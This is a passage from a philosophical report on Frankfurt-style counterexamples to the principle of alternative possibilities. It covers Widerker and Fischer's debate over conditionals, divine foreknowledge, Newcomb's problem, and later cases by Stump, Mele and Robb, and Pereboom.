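Widerker and Katzoff ask what justifies the third step. If the absence of the Reagan sign is causally necessary for deciding for Carter, then the sign itself determined that Jones would not decide for Carter, and Fischer's case again involves a determined decision. Otherwise the step seems to rely on contraposition, the rule that "if A, then B" implies "if not B, then not A". Citing David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973), Widerker and Katzoff point out that contraposition fails for counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have happened.

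### Three possible worlds

The failure is easiest to see with three possible worlds. None of them includes Black's device, because it would change the decision in the third.

| World | Sign | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **A (actual)** | Reagan | Reagan |
| **B** | Reagan | Carter |
| **C** | Carter | Carter |

Worlds A and B are exactly alike until the moment of decision. World C differs from them earlier, when Jones shows the other sign. If the decision is undetermined even after Jones has shown the Reagan sign, B must be possible.

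Fischer's conditional can first be read as a *counterfactual*. It is then true if, among the worlds in which Jones shows the Reagan sign, those most like the actual world are ones in which he decides for Reagan. In the actual world, A, he shows the sign and decides for Reagan. No world is more like A than A itself, so the conditional is true. Its contrapositive is that if Jones had decided for Carter, he would not have shown the Reagan sign. To test this, we compare B and C, the worlds in which he decides for Carter. B has the same past as A right up to the decision, so it is naturally the closer of the two. But Jones shows the Reagan sign in B, so if he had decided for Carter, he would have done so in spite of the sign. The contrapositive is therefore false, although the original conditional is true.

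A defender of Fischer could say that C is closer because Jones acts in character there. The contrapositive would then be true. But B would still be possible and would still have the same past as A. For a libertarian, whether Jones could have decided for Carter with the past held fixed depends on whether B exists, even if many other worlds are more similar to the actual one.

The conditional can also be read as *material*, in which case it means only that Jones does not in fact show the Reagan sign and then fail to decide for Reagan. Contraposition is valid for material conditionals, but here it helps Fischer's argument very little. The conditional is true in A simply because Jones decided for Reagan, and it would have been true even if he had made that decision by tossing a coin. If he had decided for Carter instead, B would have been the actual world, and the conditional would have been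 false even though the past was the same.

Fischer's argument works if the conditional is *strict*, meaning there is no possible world in which Jones shows the Reagan sign and decides for Carter. This rules out B and leaves C as the only world in which he decides for Carter. C has a different past, so if the past is held fixed, he has to decide for Reagan.

| Reading of the conditional | Is contraposition valid? | Is world B ruled out? | Does Fischer's conclusion follow? |
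|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual** | No | No | No |
| **Material** | Yes | No | No |
| **Strict** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the strict reading, something has to make B impossible. If the laws of nature make it impossible, given Jones's past, then the decision is determined and Widerker's original argument still applies. Widerker and Katzoff consider whether the necessity might instead be of a special "Molinist" kind. They say Fischer would have to explain what this necessity is and how it supports the inference, since otherwise it looks invented for the purpose.

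Fischer could try to avoid contraposition by holding fixed both the sign and the facts about Jones's character that made the conditional true, and saying that together they leave Jones only one choice. But if those facts belong to the past, they also hold in B, which has the same past as A. Either B is possible and the facts do not guarantee the decision, or B is impossible and Jones's past rules out every other decision. Fischer would then have to say that the past does this without causing anything. Adams could not make sense of such certainty without determination in the butcher's case, and Fischer's reply does not explain it.

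Molina's own view would not help Fischer here, because on that view the truth of a would-conditional leaves the person able to choose otherwise.

### Jones without Black

Widerker and Katzoff have another objection that doesn't depend on the logic of conditionals. Suppose there is no Black and no device. Jones shows an inclination towards Reagan and decides for Reagan, and the same conditional is true of him. Fischer's five steps don't involve the device, so they apply to this Jones as well, and they imply that he could not have decided for Carter. But Molinists want to say that an ordinary person who chooses freely could have chosen otherwise. So if Fischer's argument is sound, Molinism is incoherent.

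Speak (1999), in *Fischer and Avoidability*, thinks this objection doesn't apply to Fischer. Fischer used "Molinism" as a convenient name for one claim, that non-causal facts can make would-conditionals about free choices true. He was not interpreting Molina, so it doesn't matter whether the claim fits with the rest of Molina's theory.

Speak is right about the name, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If facts about Ruth's character made it true that she would return the money, Fischer's argument would imply that she could not have kept it, even though nobody was controlling her. Most libertarians would take that as a reason to reject the argument. It would also make Black's device unnecessary, because the device was supposed to remove Jones's alternative without affecting his decision, and Jones's character would already have removed it. A libertarian who accepted that view of character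 could therefore give up PAP without a Frankfurt case, and this case would not persuade a libertarian who rejected the view.

Speak does not answer the point about contraposition. So Fischer's first reply succeeds only if character can rule out a choice without determining it, and until someone explains how, Widerker's five steps stand. In *Frankfurt Counterexamples*, even Hunt (1996), who rejected PAP for his own reasons, thought Widerker had shown that Frankfurt cases refute it less straightforwardly than Frankfurt's article suggested.

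### Dennett's model of deliberation

In his second reply, Fischer accepts that the sign determines the decision and puts the chance earlier. He takes the idea from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 1978 proposed a theory of decision that he thought libertarians ought to want. *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* begins with a machine that Dennett calls an answer box, which has Yes and No buttons and Yes and No pedals. Once a minute, the chance decay of radium determines whether a screen shows an instruction to use the buttons or the pedals. The subject gets a reward for following the instructions and a bonus for correctly answering ten easy questions, such as whether fish swim.

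A physicist who knew everything about the subject's body at the start could not predict whether she would answer the sixth question with a finger or a foot. Someone who knows only that she understands the questions and wants the money can predict that she will answer No. Dennett calls this way of predicting people, by what they believe and want, the intentional stance. But he admits the example is a "cheap trick". The physicist can also work out that she will press one of the two Nos. Chance affects how she answers, but the answer itself may be fully determined.

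Dennett then considers chance inside the person. A random process in the brain might settle which of several hundred identical soup cans a shopper reaches for. This wouldn't make her behaviour unintelligible, but it wouldn't help a libertarian much. Someone who decides to murder his neighbour is no freer because chance affected the path of the blow. Putting chance between a person's final judgment about what to do and her decision wouldn't help either, because once she had worked out the best course of action, something like a coin toss would determine whether she took it.

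Dennett puts chance before the final judgment. He imagines a doctoral student who has a week to choose between jobs at Swarthmore College and the University of Chicago. Various considerations, A to F, occur to her, such as the salaries, the students and the teaching load. She could go on thinking, but like most people she stops at some point, and she chooses Swarthmore on the basis of A to F. After accepting the job, she thinks of a further consideration, G, and realizes that it would have made her choose Chicago.

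Dennett suggests that chance may partly determine which considerations occur to someone in time. If so, even a person who knew all of the student's settled beliefs and preferences could predict only that she will choose Swarthmore if just A to F occur to her, and Chicago if G does too. Either choice will make sense afterwards, because she will have reasons for it. Dennett thinks the model explains why people feel that their decisions are their own, since they select and weigh the considerations that occur to them partly by chance. Moral education also has a use in this model, because it can make some considerations more likely to occur without guaranteeing them.

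He then concedes that chance may contribute nothing to the student's deliberation. A computer's random number generator follows a fixed procedure and still produces numbers without any pattern. If the student's considerations came from a process like that, she would deliberate just as well, and perhaps nobody examining her brain could ever tell the difference. Fischer can accept this, because he needs only the claim that someone could hold Dennett's model and still be a libertarian.

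### The judgment as the sign

Fischer applies the model to Jones. Chance affects which considerations occur to Jones, or in what order. Jones then judges that it would be best to vote for Reagan, and this judgment causes him to decide for Reagan and leaves no other possibility. The judgment is Black's prior sign. If Jones had judged in favour of Carter, the device would have intervened before he could decide. Jones therefore cannot decide for Carter at any relevant time, although the sequence leading to his decision was not deterministic throughout.

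This version avoids the gap that Widerker found. Black's prediction can be infallible because the judgment is causally sufficient for the decision. But that also makes the decision determined, under the definition that Widerker insists on and this discussion has used throughout. Fischer says that in 1982 he claimed only that the sequence leading to the decision was not deterministic, and he accuses Widerker of considering too few kinds of libertarian. He is entitled to defend that claim, but it means his second reply gives no example of a decision that is both undetermined and infallibly predictable. The reply defends the view that a person can be responsible for a determined decision if chance played a part before it.

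Widerker and Katzoff answer that few libertarians hold such a view. Most think a free decision cannot be determined by what comes immediately before it, even if something earlier was left to chance. Widerker and Katzoff also argue that people's judgments do not determine their decisions. In their example, Mona knows that Mike will come to apologize for treating her badly, as he has many times before. After thinking it over, she concludes that she should send him away for good. Then he appears at the door with roses, and she decides to give him another chance.

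Widerker and Katzoff explain this with Alfred Mele's distinction between how good a person judges her reasons to be and how strongly they move her. Mona judges her reasons for sending Mike away to be better, but her reasons for forgiving him turn out to be stronger. They rightly remark that "the end of the story is predictable". A friend who knew Mona could have predicted it fairly reliably by ignoring her judgment and considering what she had done before, while a controller who relied on her judgment would have predicted wrongly.

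Speak replies that Fischer needs only one case in which a judgment determines a decision. Weakness of will like Mona's shows that judgments don't always do this. But Fischer would be refuted only if anyone could act against her judgment in any situation, and a single example cannot establish that. There could still be someone who, on some occasion, cannot act against her judgment, and Fischer could build his Frankfurt case around her.

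Speak is right about what the example proves. But a libertarian can accept that such a person exists and still explain her responsibility in the usual way. Widerker notes that people can be responsible for a determined act by being responsible for whatever determined it. A man who freely gets drunk may be to blame for what he does after losing control of himself. Similarly, someone whose judgment determines her decision may be responsible for the decision because she is responsible for the judgment. A libertarian will say that she must have been able to judge differently.

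### The drowning baby

Fischer anticipated this and gave an example. A baby has fallen into a swimming pool in front of you and is about to drown. You can easily pick it up, and you have no reason not to. The order in which your thoughts occur may be a matter of chance, but you judge that you should save the baby, and this judgment determines your decision. A controller like Black would have intervened if you had judged otherwise. Fischer says that you are responsible for deciding to save the baby, although you could not have decided anything else.

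Fischer doesn't deny that you could have made a different judgment. But that would have meant judging, for no good reason, that it was best to let the baby drown. He finds it implausible that you are responsible for saving the baby *because* you could have judged so badly. In *The Metaphysics of Free Will* (1994), he had made a similar argument about other slight alternatives that remain in Frankfurt cases, which he called flickers of freedom. Even if they exist, he thought, they are too insubstantial to make anyone responsible.

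Widerker and Katzoff doubt that a normal person could judge it best to do something for which she sees no good reason. They suggest that she could still have made "simply a different judgment". They imagine someone who usually takes the easy way out but this time did his duty, though he might not have. They argue that if he had been unable to judge differently, his judgment must have been either determined or random, and either way he would not have been responsible for it. They conclude that an alternative judgment is necessary for responsibility, even if it seems trivial.

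Speak asks what this different judgment could be. Perhaps you could have judged a moment later that you should save the baby, or decided to pull it out by the arms instead of the feet, but it is hard to see why your responsibility should depend on that. Or perhaps you could have made a hasty judgment that ignored the danger, or judged that walking away would be more convenient. If such a judgment could not have led you to act differently, it seems irrelevant. If it could have, your responsibility depends on your having been able to act irrationally, which Fischer found implausible. Speak concludes that Widerker and Katzoff have found an alternative but have not shown that it matters.

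This is a fair criticism of their argument, but it doesn't show that PAP is false. PAP says that an alternative is necessary for responsibility, and something can be necessary without being what makes a person responsible. An election is fair only if the voters could have chosen someone else, but the winner holds office because of the votes she received. A libertarian can agree with Fischer that you deserve credit for the reasons you acted on, and add that you would not deserve it if your judgment had been determined.

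The example has another weakness, which Speak's defence reveals. He says that if no normal person could have judged otherwise, then a normal person who saves the baby is responsible without having an alternative. But then every order in which your thoughts could have occurred leads to the same judgment. Chance affects how you reach the judgment, just as it affects whether Dennett's subject uses a finger or a foot, but the judgment itself is determined. People who are sure that you are responsible anyway have a reason to reject the libertarian view of responsibility, whether or not anyone is standing by to control you.

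If instead you could have judged otherwise, your decision was unavoidable only once you had made the judgment, and a libertarian can say you are responsible because the judgment was up to you. To also remove that alternative, the controller would need an earlier sign of what you were going to judge. Widerker's argument would then apply to that sign, which would either determine your judgment or leave you able to make a different one.

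## Foreknowledge that does not cause what it foresees, 1996 onwards

Black needs a sign to predict a decision, and a sign that guarantees a decision seems to do so by determining it. In 1996 Hunt, of Whittier College, suggested that critics of PAP use a different predictor, the God of traditional theology, who has always known what each person will do, cannot be wrong, and does not need to infer it from a blush or an inclination. If such a predictor is possible, its knowledge might leave a person only one possible choice without causing anything.

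### How a belief could rule out alternatives

The argument that foreknowledge rules out alternatives is ancient, and the American philosopher Nelson Pike gave it its best-known modern form in 1965. Fischer calls his own short version the Basic Argument. Applied to Ruth and the extra change, it runs as follows:

1. A century ago, God believed that Ruth would return the money today.
2. God cannot be mistaken, so she returns it in every possible world in which God held that belief.
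3. Ruth can keep the money only if she keeps it in some possible world with exactly the same past.
4. The past includes God's belief, so there is no such world, and she cannot keep the money.

Widerker and Katzoff had asked what, apart from a cause, could rule out a world in which Jones has the same past and decides for Carter. An infallible belief about his choice could, because no possible world contains both the belief and the contrary choice. The conditional from the belief to the foreseen choice is therefore strict, and the inference that failed in Fischer's voting example is valid here.

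So far in this report, whenever the past left only one outcome possible, some earlier condition was causally sufficient for that outcome. God's belief would be an exception, because it would rule out every other choice without causing the one made. I will still call a choice undetermined if nothing causes it to go one way, even if God foreknows it.

Open theists resist the argument by denying that God has beliefs about free choices in advance. Boethius and Aquinas instead placed God outside time, so on their view God did not believe anything *a century ago*. Ockhamists, named after William of Ockham, accept that God had the belief but deny that it is a fixed part of the past. Some facts about the past, they argue, are partly about later times. For example, John F. Kennedy was killed 49 years before Fischer and Neal Tognazzini wrote a certain paper, but they could have made that false by waiting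 another year. Such facts are called soft facts, and facts solely about the past are called hard facts.

Fischer (2017) replies in *Book Symposium on “Our Fate”* that God's belief has a hard element even if it is partly about the future. God was already in the state of having that belief, and nobody can now act in a way that would require God not to have been in that state.

Michael Bergmann and Philip Swenson suggest that a past fact is fixed only if it doesn't depend on what we do now. On this view, God believed that Ruth would return the money because she was going to return it, so she can still keep it. If she did, God would have believed something else. A past cause of her choice would not depend on her choice in this way, so determinism would still take away her alternatives.

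Fischer objects that this dependence gives Ruth control over God's belief only if she is able to keep the money, which is the point at issue. He also thinks that the whole hard past is fixed, and gives an example. On Monday, Sam saw a boy slip on ice and get badly hurt. Given Sam's character, if he were to go skating on Tuesday, the accident would not have happened. That would be a crazy reason for Sam to go skating. But the accident doesn't depend on whether Sam goes skating, so Bergmann and Swenson can also treat it as fixed. The example supports a principle that both sides accept, but doesn't show whether God's beliefs fall under it.

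### Forcing an act and knowing about it

Hunt, Widerker and Fischer reject Ockhamism and agree that foreknowledge would rule out alternatives. Hunt therefore looks to foreknowledge itself for a counterexample to PAP, meaning a case in which a person has no alternatives but is still responsible. He compares a mechanism that would force an act with one that only produces an infallible belief that the act will occur.

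| | Does it remove the alternatives? | Is the person still responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| **Forcing mechanism, active** | Yes | No, because it causes the act |
| **Forcing mechanism, on standby** | Only if something guarantees what the person will do | Not for a libertarian, if the guarantee determines the act |
| **Infallible belief** | Yes | Yes, according to Hunt |

Widerker's objection applies to a standby mechanism, which needs a trigger. God's belief has no trigger, since God has it whatever the person is going to do. Frankfurt had argued that Jones is responsible because Black played no part in leading him to act. Hunt thinks it is even clearer that God's knowledge plays no part in what a person does. God knew a hundred years ago that Hunt would write his paper, but God's knowledge was not why he wrote it. Hunt calls foreknowledge a "pure counterexample" to PAP.

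Hunt also argues that a successful Frankfurt case would not have settled the theological question, because a defender of PAP could add an exception for mechanisms on standby and still apply the principle to foreknowledge. He admits that Frankfurt cases may help psychologically, by making it look less like special pleading to give up PAP for theological reasons.

### Widerker's reply

Widerker (2000) raised three objections in *Theological Fatalism and Frankfurt Counterexamples to the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*. Hunt (2002) answered them in *On a Theological Counterexample to the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, using the example of Jones deciding to mow his lawn.

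Widerker first compares God's belief to a law of nature. Libertarians would not call Jones free if the past and the laws necessitated his decision, so Widerker asks why they should call him free if God's earlier belief necessitates it. Hunt answers that libertarians might object to natural necessitation because it removes alternatives, but that objection just reasserts PAP. They might instead object because it places the source of the act outside the person, which foreknowledge doesn't do. Hunt quotes Augustine, who compares foreknowledge to memory, since remembering a past event does not force it to have happened.

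Widerker's next objection is that foreknowledge fails a test that Frankfurt cases pass. In those cases, Jones would have decided in the same way and for the same reasons without Black. But if God exists and is all-knowing in every possible world, we cannot remove God's belief without changing the decision, because the closest world in which God lacks the belief is one in which Jones decides not to mow. Hunt replies that we can still *imagine* that there is no God, or that God doesn't know the future, without changing anything about Jones's decision. This seems right to me, because the test was meant to show whether the thing that rules out alternatives helps to explain the act, and God's belief doesn't explain why Jones mowed.

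Hunt finds the remaining objection much harder to answer. Suppose God foreknew that Adam would eat the forbidden fruit, and we blame Adam for eating it. Adam can ask what he should have done instead. If he could have done nothing else, it is hard to see how he *should* have done anything else. Widerker calls this the W-defence.

One response is that people are responsible for whatever originates in them, whether or not they had an alternative. Hunt thinks this revises ordinary morality too much to rely on alone. He prefers to question whether having the power to do something requires a possible world in which one does it. In an example from Erik Wielenberg, Hercules is strong enough to lift any ten-pound stone, but one such stone is by its nature too slippery for a human being to grip. Hercules is by his nature human, so he doesn't lift it in any possible world, yet he still seems strong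 enough to lift it. Perhaps Adam likewise had the power to refuse the fruit, although God's belief ruled out every world in which he refused. Hunt admits he has no full account of such a power.

This response weakens his counterexample. If Adam could have refused in the sense that matters for blame, he could have done otherwise, and the case is consistent with PAP as Frankfurt stated it. The case then refutes only the stronger principle that responsibility requires a possible alternative future. If Adam could not have refused in that sense, Adam still has the W-defence.

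### What Molinism takes for granted

Hunt's example needs only the assumption that God has foreknowledge. Molinists try to explain how God has it, through middle knowledge of what each person would freely do. Fischer denies that this also shows how foreknowledge leaves people free, as some philosophers have thought. He compares God's choice of a world to picking a film when you have already seen them all. Once you pick one, you know what will happen. On the Molinist account, once God decides to put Ruth in the shop, God knows in advance that she will return the money and that she will be free to keep it. But if the Basic Argument is sound, no one could know both. Someone who replies that Molinism implies otherwise rejects the argument's conclusion without finding a mistake in its premises.

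A Molinist might add that God's beliefs are soft facts, but then Ockhamism would be answering the argument, not middle knowledge.

Jäger (2013), in *Molinism and Theological Compatibilism*, replies that Molina did have an answer to the Basic Argument, because he placed God outside time. The argument starts from a belief that God held at some earlier date, and Molina's God has no such beliefs. Fischer recognizes timelessness as a possible answer but treats it as separate from Molinism, whereas Jäger thinks it is part of Molina's view.

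Jäger also considers a version of the argument in which God is timeless. In this version, Ruth cannot causally influence what God timelessly believes, and God's belief entails that she returns the money, so she cannot causally influence whether she returns it. Jäger doubts the first premise. We deny that people can influence the past because a cause would then come after its effect, but a timeless belief isn't earlier than anything. He also rejects the inference, using an example based on Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*. Twelve people stab a man, each wound is enough to kill him, and no attacker can influence what the others do. So each attacker helps to cause the death, even though the other stabbings guarantee it and the attacker cannot influence them.

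The example counts against the inference as he states it, but it concerns whether a person contributes to an outcome, not whether they could have prevented it. None of the twelve could have saved the victim by holding back. At most it shows that Ruth can cause a foreknown act, which Hunt and Fischer already accept. When Jäger turns to whether people have a *choice* about such acts, he relies on Molina's claim that God holds the beliefs he holds because of what we do. That is close to Bergmann and Swenson's view, and middle knowledge adds little to it.

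Fischer's criticism is consistent with his appeal to Molinism in 1995, when he used it to defend his voting example, because he used the word differently. In 1995 it meant only that non-causal facts might make a would-conditional about Jones true, not that Jones could still have decided otherwise. In 2009 it includes Molina's view that free people can do otherwise, and Fischer denies that Molinists have shown this to be compatible with foreknowledge. Both times he argues from the fixity of the past that someone might know an undetermined choice in advance, but that this would not assure the person of an alternative. The later argument is stronger because God's infallibility supplies the strict conditional that Jones's character could not.

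### Evidence and infallibility

Fischer says Molinism explains the "nuts and bolts" of foreknowledge without showing that foreknowledge is compatible with freedom. Similarly, someone could follow a manual for building a time machine without being able to answer a philosopher who thinks time travel is incoherent. Mooney, in *Does Molinism Reconcile Freedom and Foreknowledge?*, thinks a good enough manual might also help with the philosophical problem by changing our minds about what the past rules out. But he finds the Molinist manual incomplete because it doesn't explain how God knows what people would freely do.

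In *Our Fate* (2016), a collection of his essays, Fischer offers his own explanation, which he calls the "Bootstrapping View". Rhoda discusses it in *Bootstrapping Divine Foreknowledge?*. On this view, God starts with evidence about a future choice that falls short of a guarantee, much as Ruth's friend does. Such evidence can be enough for knowledge, but God also knows that he is infallible. Since he believes that Ruth will return the money, and he cannot believe anything false, he can be certain that she will.

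This looks circular, because God is infallible only if all his beliefs are true, including this one. Fischer can reply that the evidence justifies the belief, while God's knowledge of his own nature, which he doesn't infer from this belief, makes it certain. A person who trusted her own forecasts in this way would be reasoning badly, because she has no independent assurance that she is never wrong.

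That may remove the circularity, but it leaves a larger problem. Suppose God has only the evidence about Jones's vote, which gives a 0.98 chance of a vote in favour. If he believed what the evidence supports, he would be wrong whenever Jones voted against. He couldn't avoid this by suspending judgment in just those cases, because the evidence doesn't distinguish them from the rest. If God is right every time, something besides the evidence must explain why. Infallibility would entitle him to be certain of his beliefs, but it doesn't explain how they come to be true.

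So nobody has shown that an infallible predictor of undetermined choices is impossible, or explained how one would work. Hunt's counterexample works only if such a predictor is possible. Todd, in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, argues that opponents of foreknowledge need not accept that anything could limit freedom without causing what people do. If his title is right, any choice God foreknows is determined, and libertarians can dismiss Hunt's example for the same reason they dismissed Fischer's.

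### Newcomb's problem

A predictor can create a similar puzzle without being infallible. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

Suppose she is right about 98 per cent of the people who take one box and 98 per cent of those who take both. Those who take one box receive 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 on average, and those who take both receive 0.02 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $21,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good result, which is taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends the act that does most to bring about a good result. That is taking both, because your choice cannot change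 what is already in the opaque box and taking both gets you an extra $1,000. If the predictor were infallible and the Basic Argument were sound, you would have only one option, so there would be no choice for either theory to guide.

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Two-boxers often reply that they never had the opportunity, because most of them faced an empty opaque box. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that nobody who accepts a standard Frankfurt case can use this defence. He starts with an updated version of Fischer's example, in which Jones votes by pressing O for Obama or M for McCain. A certain pattern always appears in Jones's brain shortly before he decides to press M, though it can also appear when he doesn't. Black has implanted a chip that detects this pattern. Ahmed then changes what Black does with the information.

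| Case | If the chip detects the pattern | What Jones has an opportunity to do |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Black makes Jones choose and vote for Obama | He cannot vote for McCain |
| **2** | Black does nothing | He can vote for McCain |
| **3** | Black resets the machine so that either button records a vote for Obama | He can press M, but cannot record a vote for McCain |
| **4** | Black resets a payment machine so that either button pays $1 million | He can press M, but cannot press M without getting $1 million |

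In the fourth case, pressing O always pays $1,000, in addition to any $1 million prize. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box. Evidential decision theory recommends M as long as Jones thinks the pattern appears in fewer than 99.9 per cent of the cases in which people press O. Suppose he presses O, the chip has found nothing, and he gets $1,000. He had an opportunity to press M, and no opportunity to press M without getting $1 million. He therefore had an opportunity to get $1 million, so he cannot excuse his choice by saying that he had no such opportunity.

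An objection based on Widerker's argument is that Jones could not decide to press M just then without the pattern, so perhaps he had no opportunity to press it. Ahmed replies that Jones could have waited and pressed it later. He adds that the pattern might be very likely, but not certain, to precede a press of M. Then Jones might press M without the pattern and get nothing, but Ahmed thinks Black has still removed that opportunity for all practical purposes. He compares Jones to a prisoner behind a combination lock with 100 million settings, who might hit on the right one but has no real opportunity to leave.

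A libertarian should resist the comparison, because making an act unlikely doesn't make someone unable to do it. But this doesn't refute Ahmed, who concludes only that if Black takes away Jones's opportunity in the first case, the two-boxer's defence fails in the fourth.

A two-boxer can reject the "if" by judging Jones's opportunities by what would have happened if he had chosen differently, with everything that doesn't causally depend on his choice held fixed. In the payment case, he would have pressed M and got nothing, so he had no opportunity to get the million. In the voting case, the chip had found nothing, so Black would have stayed idle and Jones would have voted for McCain. A two-boxer who uses this defence has to side with Widerker about the voter, so anyone who accepts Fischer's example needs a different defence of taking both boxes.

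## Later Frankfurt cases and Widerker's change of mind

God, as Hunt describes him, needs no sign of what a person will do. Philosophers who wanted a human controller had the harder task of removing Jones's alternatives without relying on an earlier state that determines his decision. Between 1996 and 2009 they tried putting the sign inside the decision, starting a backup process that needs no sign, blocking the alternatives in advance, and watching for something Jones would have to do before he could decide otherwise. In 2006 Widerker himself gave up PAP because of a case with no controller.

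### A sign inside the decision

Eleonore Stump, in *Moral responsibility without alternative possibilities*, defends her own version of Fischer's voting example against Widerker. A neurosurgeon called Grey wants Jones to vote Republican. Grey has found that whenever Jones wills to vote Republican, a sequence of neurons fires, with *a*, *b* and *c* near its beginning. Willing to vote Democrat goes with a different sequence, with *x*, *y* and *z* near its beginning. If *x*, *y* and *z* fire, Grey's neuroscope stops that sequence and starts the Republican one. In fact *a*, *b* and *c* fire, and the neuroscope does nothing.

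Grey cannot predict the decision before it begins, and he doesn't have to. The firing of *a*, *b* and *c* is the first part of the decision, so there is no earlier sign that might determine it.

Widerker suggested, but did not insist, that *a*, *b* and *c* cause the rest of the sequence and so determine the act that accompanies its completion. Stump replied that nerve signals and muscle contractions cause a hand to rise, yet libertarians still think that people freely raise their hands. If an undetermined beginning is enough to make the movement free, it should also be enough to make the decision free.

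Widerker put more weight on what Jones could do before *a*, *b* and *c* fired. Without Grey, Jones could have decided for the Democrats, which required the power to prevent that firing. The neuroscope reacts only after *x*, *y* and *z* have fired, so it does not take this power away.

Stump answers that causing the neurons to fire is not a separate act. When she thinks about an electron, electrons in her brain move, but she does not perform one act of thinking and another of moving electrons. If Jones had to perform an act to start *a*, *b* and *c*, that act would have its own neurons, which he would also have to start, and so on without end. This regress would stop only at an act with no basis in the brain, and libertarians would then need Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is distinct from the body.

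The regress shows that Jones does not start his decision by a further act, but it does not rule out an alternative. If *x*, *y* and *z* had fired, as they could have, he would have begun to decide for the Democrats. If it was up to Jones which sequence began, a libertarian can say that the other sequence was his alternative. If it was not up to him, it is hard to see why he is responsible for the decision that followed.

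For dualists, Stump offers a case based on middle knowledge. God knows that in circumstances C Jones would freely will to vote Republican. If the present state of the world guarantees C, God will leave Jones alone; otherwise, God will make him will to vote Republican. C comes about, and Jones freely wills to vote Republican. God needs no foreknowledge of free acts in this case. But once C is assured, God will not intervene whatever Jones does, and on Molina's view Jones can decide otherwise in C even though he would not. Stump's claim that Jones has no alternative therefore faces the same difficulty as Fischer's appeal to Molinism.

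### A process that runs in the background

Mele and Robb's 1998 case does not rely on a prior sign of what the agent will decide. Bob is thinking about stealing Anne's car. Black secretly starts a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide at a set time to steal it, unless Bob's own deliberation produces that decision at the same time. This process is deterministic, but Bob's deliberation is not. When the time comes, Bob's deliberation produces the decision, and the process Black started causes nothing.

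Black starts the process whatever Bob seems likely to do, so he does not need to predict anything beforehand. Black can be certain that Bob will decide to steal the car, but he cannot know whether Bob's deliberation or the background process will cause the decision.

If Bob's deliberation had been leading him to leave the car alone, he might have made two contrary decisions at once. Mele and Robb therefore add that the background process would neutralise the "neural nodes" Bob would need for any other decision.

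Widerker and the Spanish philosopher Carlos Moya ask why the background process doesn't cause the decision anyway. It must still be active at the crucial moment to serve as a backup, and an active deterministic process ought to have its effect. Mele and Robb reply that Bob's brain simply works so that his deliberation pre-empts the other process when the two coincide. Their critics doubt that this is coherent. A hospital's generator can take over because it has a moment to start after the mains fail, whereas Black's process must produce the decision at exactly the time when Bob's deliberation fails to.

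The American philosopher Derk Pereboom raised a different doubt, using the example of an atom that falls in a straight line but could swerve at any point. If the atom is put in a frictionless tube that fits it exactly, it falls just as before but can no longer swerve, and Pereboom finds it unclear whether its fall is still undetermined. The same doubt applies to Bob's deliberation if the neutralised nodes leave it only one possible result.

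Moya also thinks that Bob lacks the rational control that responsibility requires. If Bob had learned that the car had an anti-theft device that kills nearly everyone who tries to steal it, he would still have decided to steal it, because he could not have decided anything else. Mele and Robb's defenders can answer that Bob's own deliberation would have responded to this information, and that only the background process would have overridden it. But this answer works only if his deliberation can still lead towards another decision, which Pereboom doubts.

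Even if Mele and Robb can meet these objections, the past, which includes Black's process, determines that Bob will decide to steal the car but leaves open how he will come to decide. Cain allows that a case of this kind might show that someone can choose freely when it is determined *that* he will make the choice but not determined that he will make it freely. Libertarians have usually denied that a free choice can be determined, without distinguishing between these two things.

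### Blocked alternatives

Fischer (2012) traces Frankfurt cases back to John Locke's example of a man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. In 2000 Hunt proposed a similar case in which a device has blocked the neural pathways in Jones's brain that could lead to other decisions. Jones, who doesn't know this, takes the remaining pathway for his own reasons and never runs into a block.

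Here too the controller can be sure of the decision without studying Jones. How much else he can foresee depends on how far the blocks extend. If they cover only the last steps before a decision, Jones could begin to decide otherwise and then be blocked, and the controller cannot tell whether this will happen. A defender of PAP can say that beginning to decide otherwise was Jones's alternative. If the blocks cover every step, Jones cannot begin to decide otherwise, and the controller can foresee everything Jones will think.

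With complete blockage, though, it is hard to see what remains undetermined. Timpe (2007) says in *Source Incompatibilism and Its Alternatives* that there is good reason to think blockage cases presuppose determinism. By the definition used here, Jones's decision is determined, since the past and the laws allow no other decision. Hunt can reply, as he does about foreknowledge, that whatever rules out the alternatives is not what leads Jones to decide. The reply is less convincing here because blocks in a brain, unlike God's beliefs, are physical conditions that limit what the brain can do.

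In *Defending Frankfurt*, Stoody (2015) uses complete blockage against a different claim, that people are responsible partly *because* they could have done otherwise. He thinks Jones is a counterexample. PAP doesn't entail this claim, so Stoody accepts that PAP may still be true even if the claim is false, but he thinks we would then have little reason to believe PAP.

A libertarian might answer that an alternative is necessary because it comes with something else that responsibility requires. Timpe's work suggests that this could be the act's origin in the person. Incompatibilists deny that anyone is responsible for a determined act, and Timpe discusses those who think origin is the main requirement for responsibility. Stump, Zagzebski and Hunt hold that an act can originate in a person who had no alternative. Kane also emphasises origin but still requires alternatives, and Timpe thinks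 the most plausible account of origin will require them too. If he is right, PAP can be true even though the alternative does not itself make anyone responsible.

### The tax evader

Pereboom looked for a sign that an agent would have to show before he could decide otherwise, but whose absence would not determine what he decides. In Tax Evasion 2, which Lockie quotes in full, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving them a certain amount of attention. He can give them this attention voluntarily, and without interference he could then still decide either way. But a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him decide to evade the tax if he became that attentive. Joe never does, and he decides on his own to evade it.

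Hunt had the same idea independently. In his case *Revenge*, Smith insults Jones, who begins to think about killing him. Jones would have to consider not killing Smith before he could decide against it, and Black will intervene if he considers it. Jones never does, and he decides to kill Smith. In *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, Hunt and Shabo (2013) use the term "buffer" for the step that Jones and Joe would have to take before they could decide otherwise.

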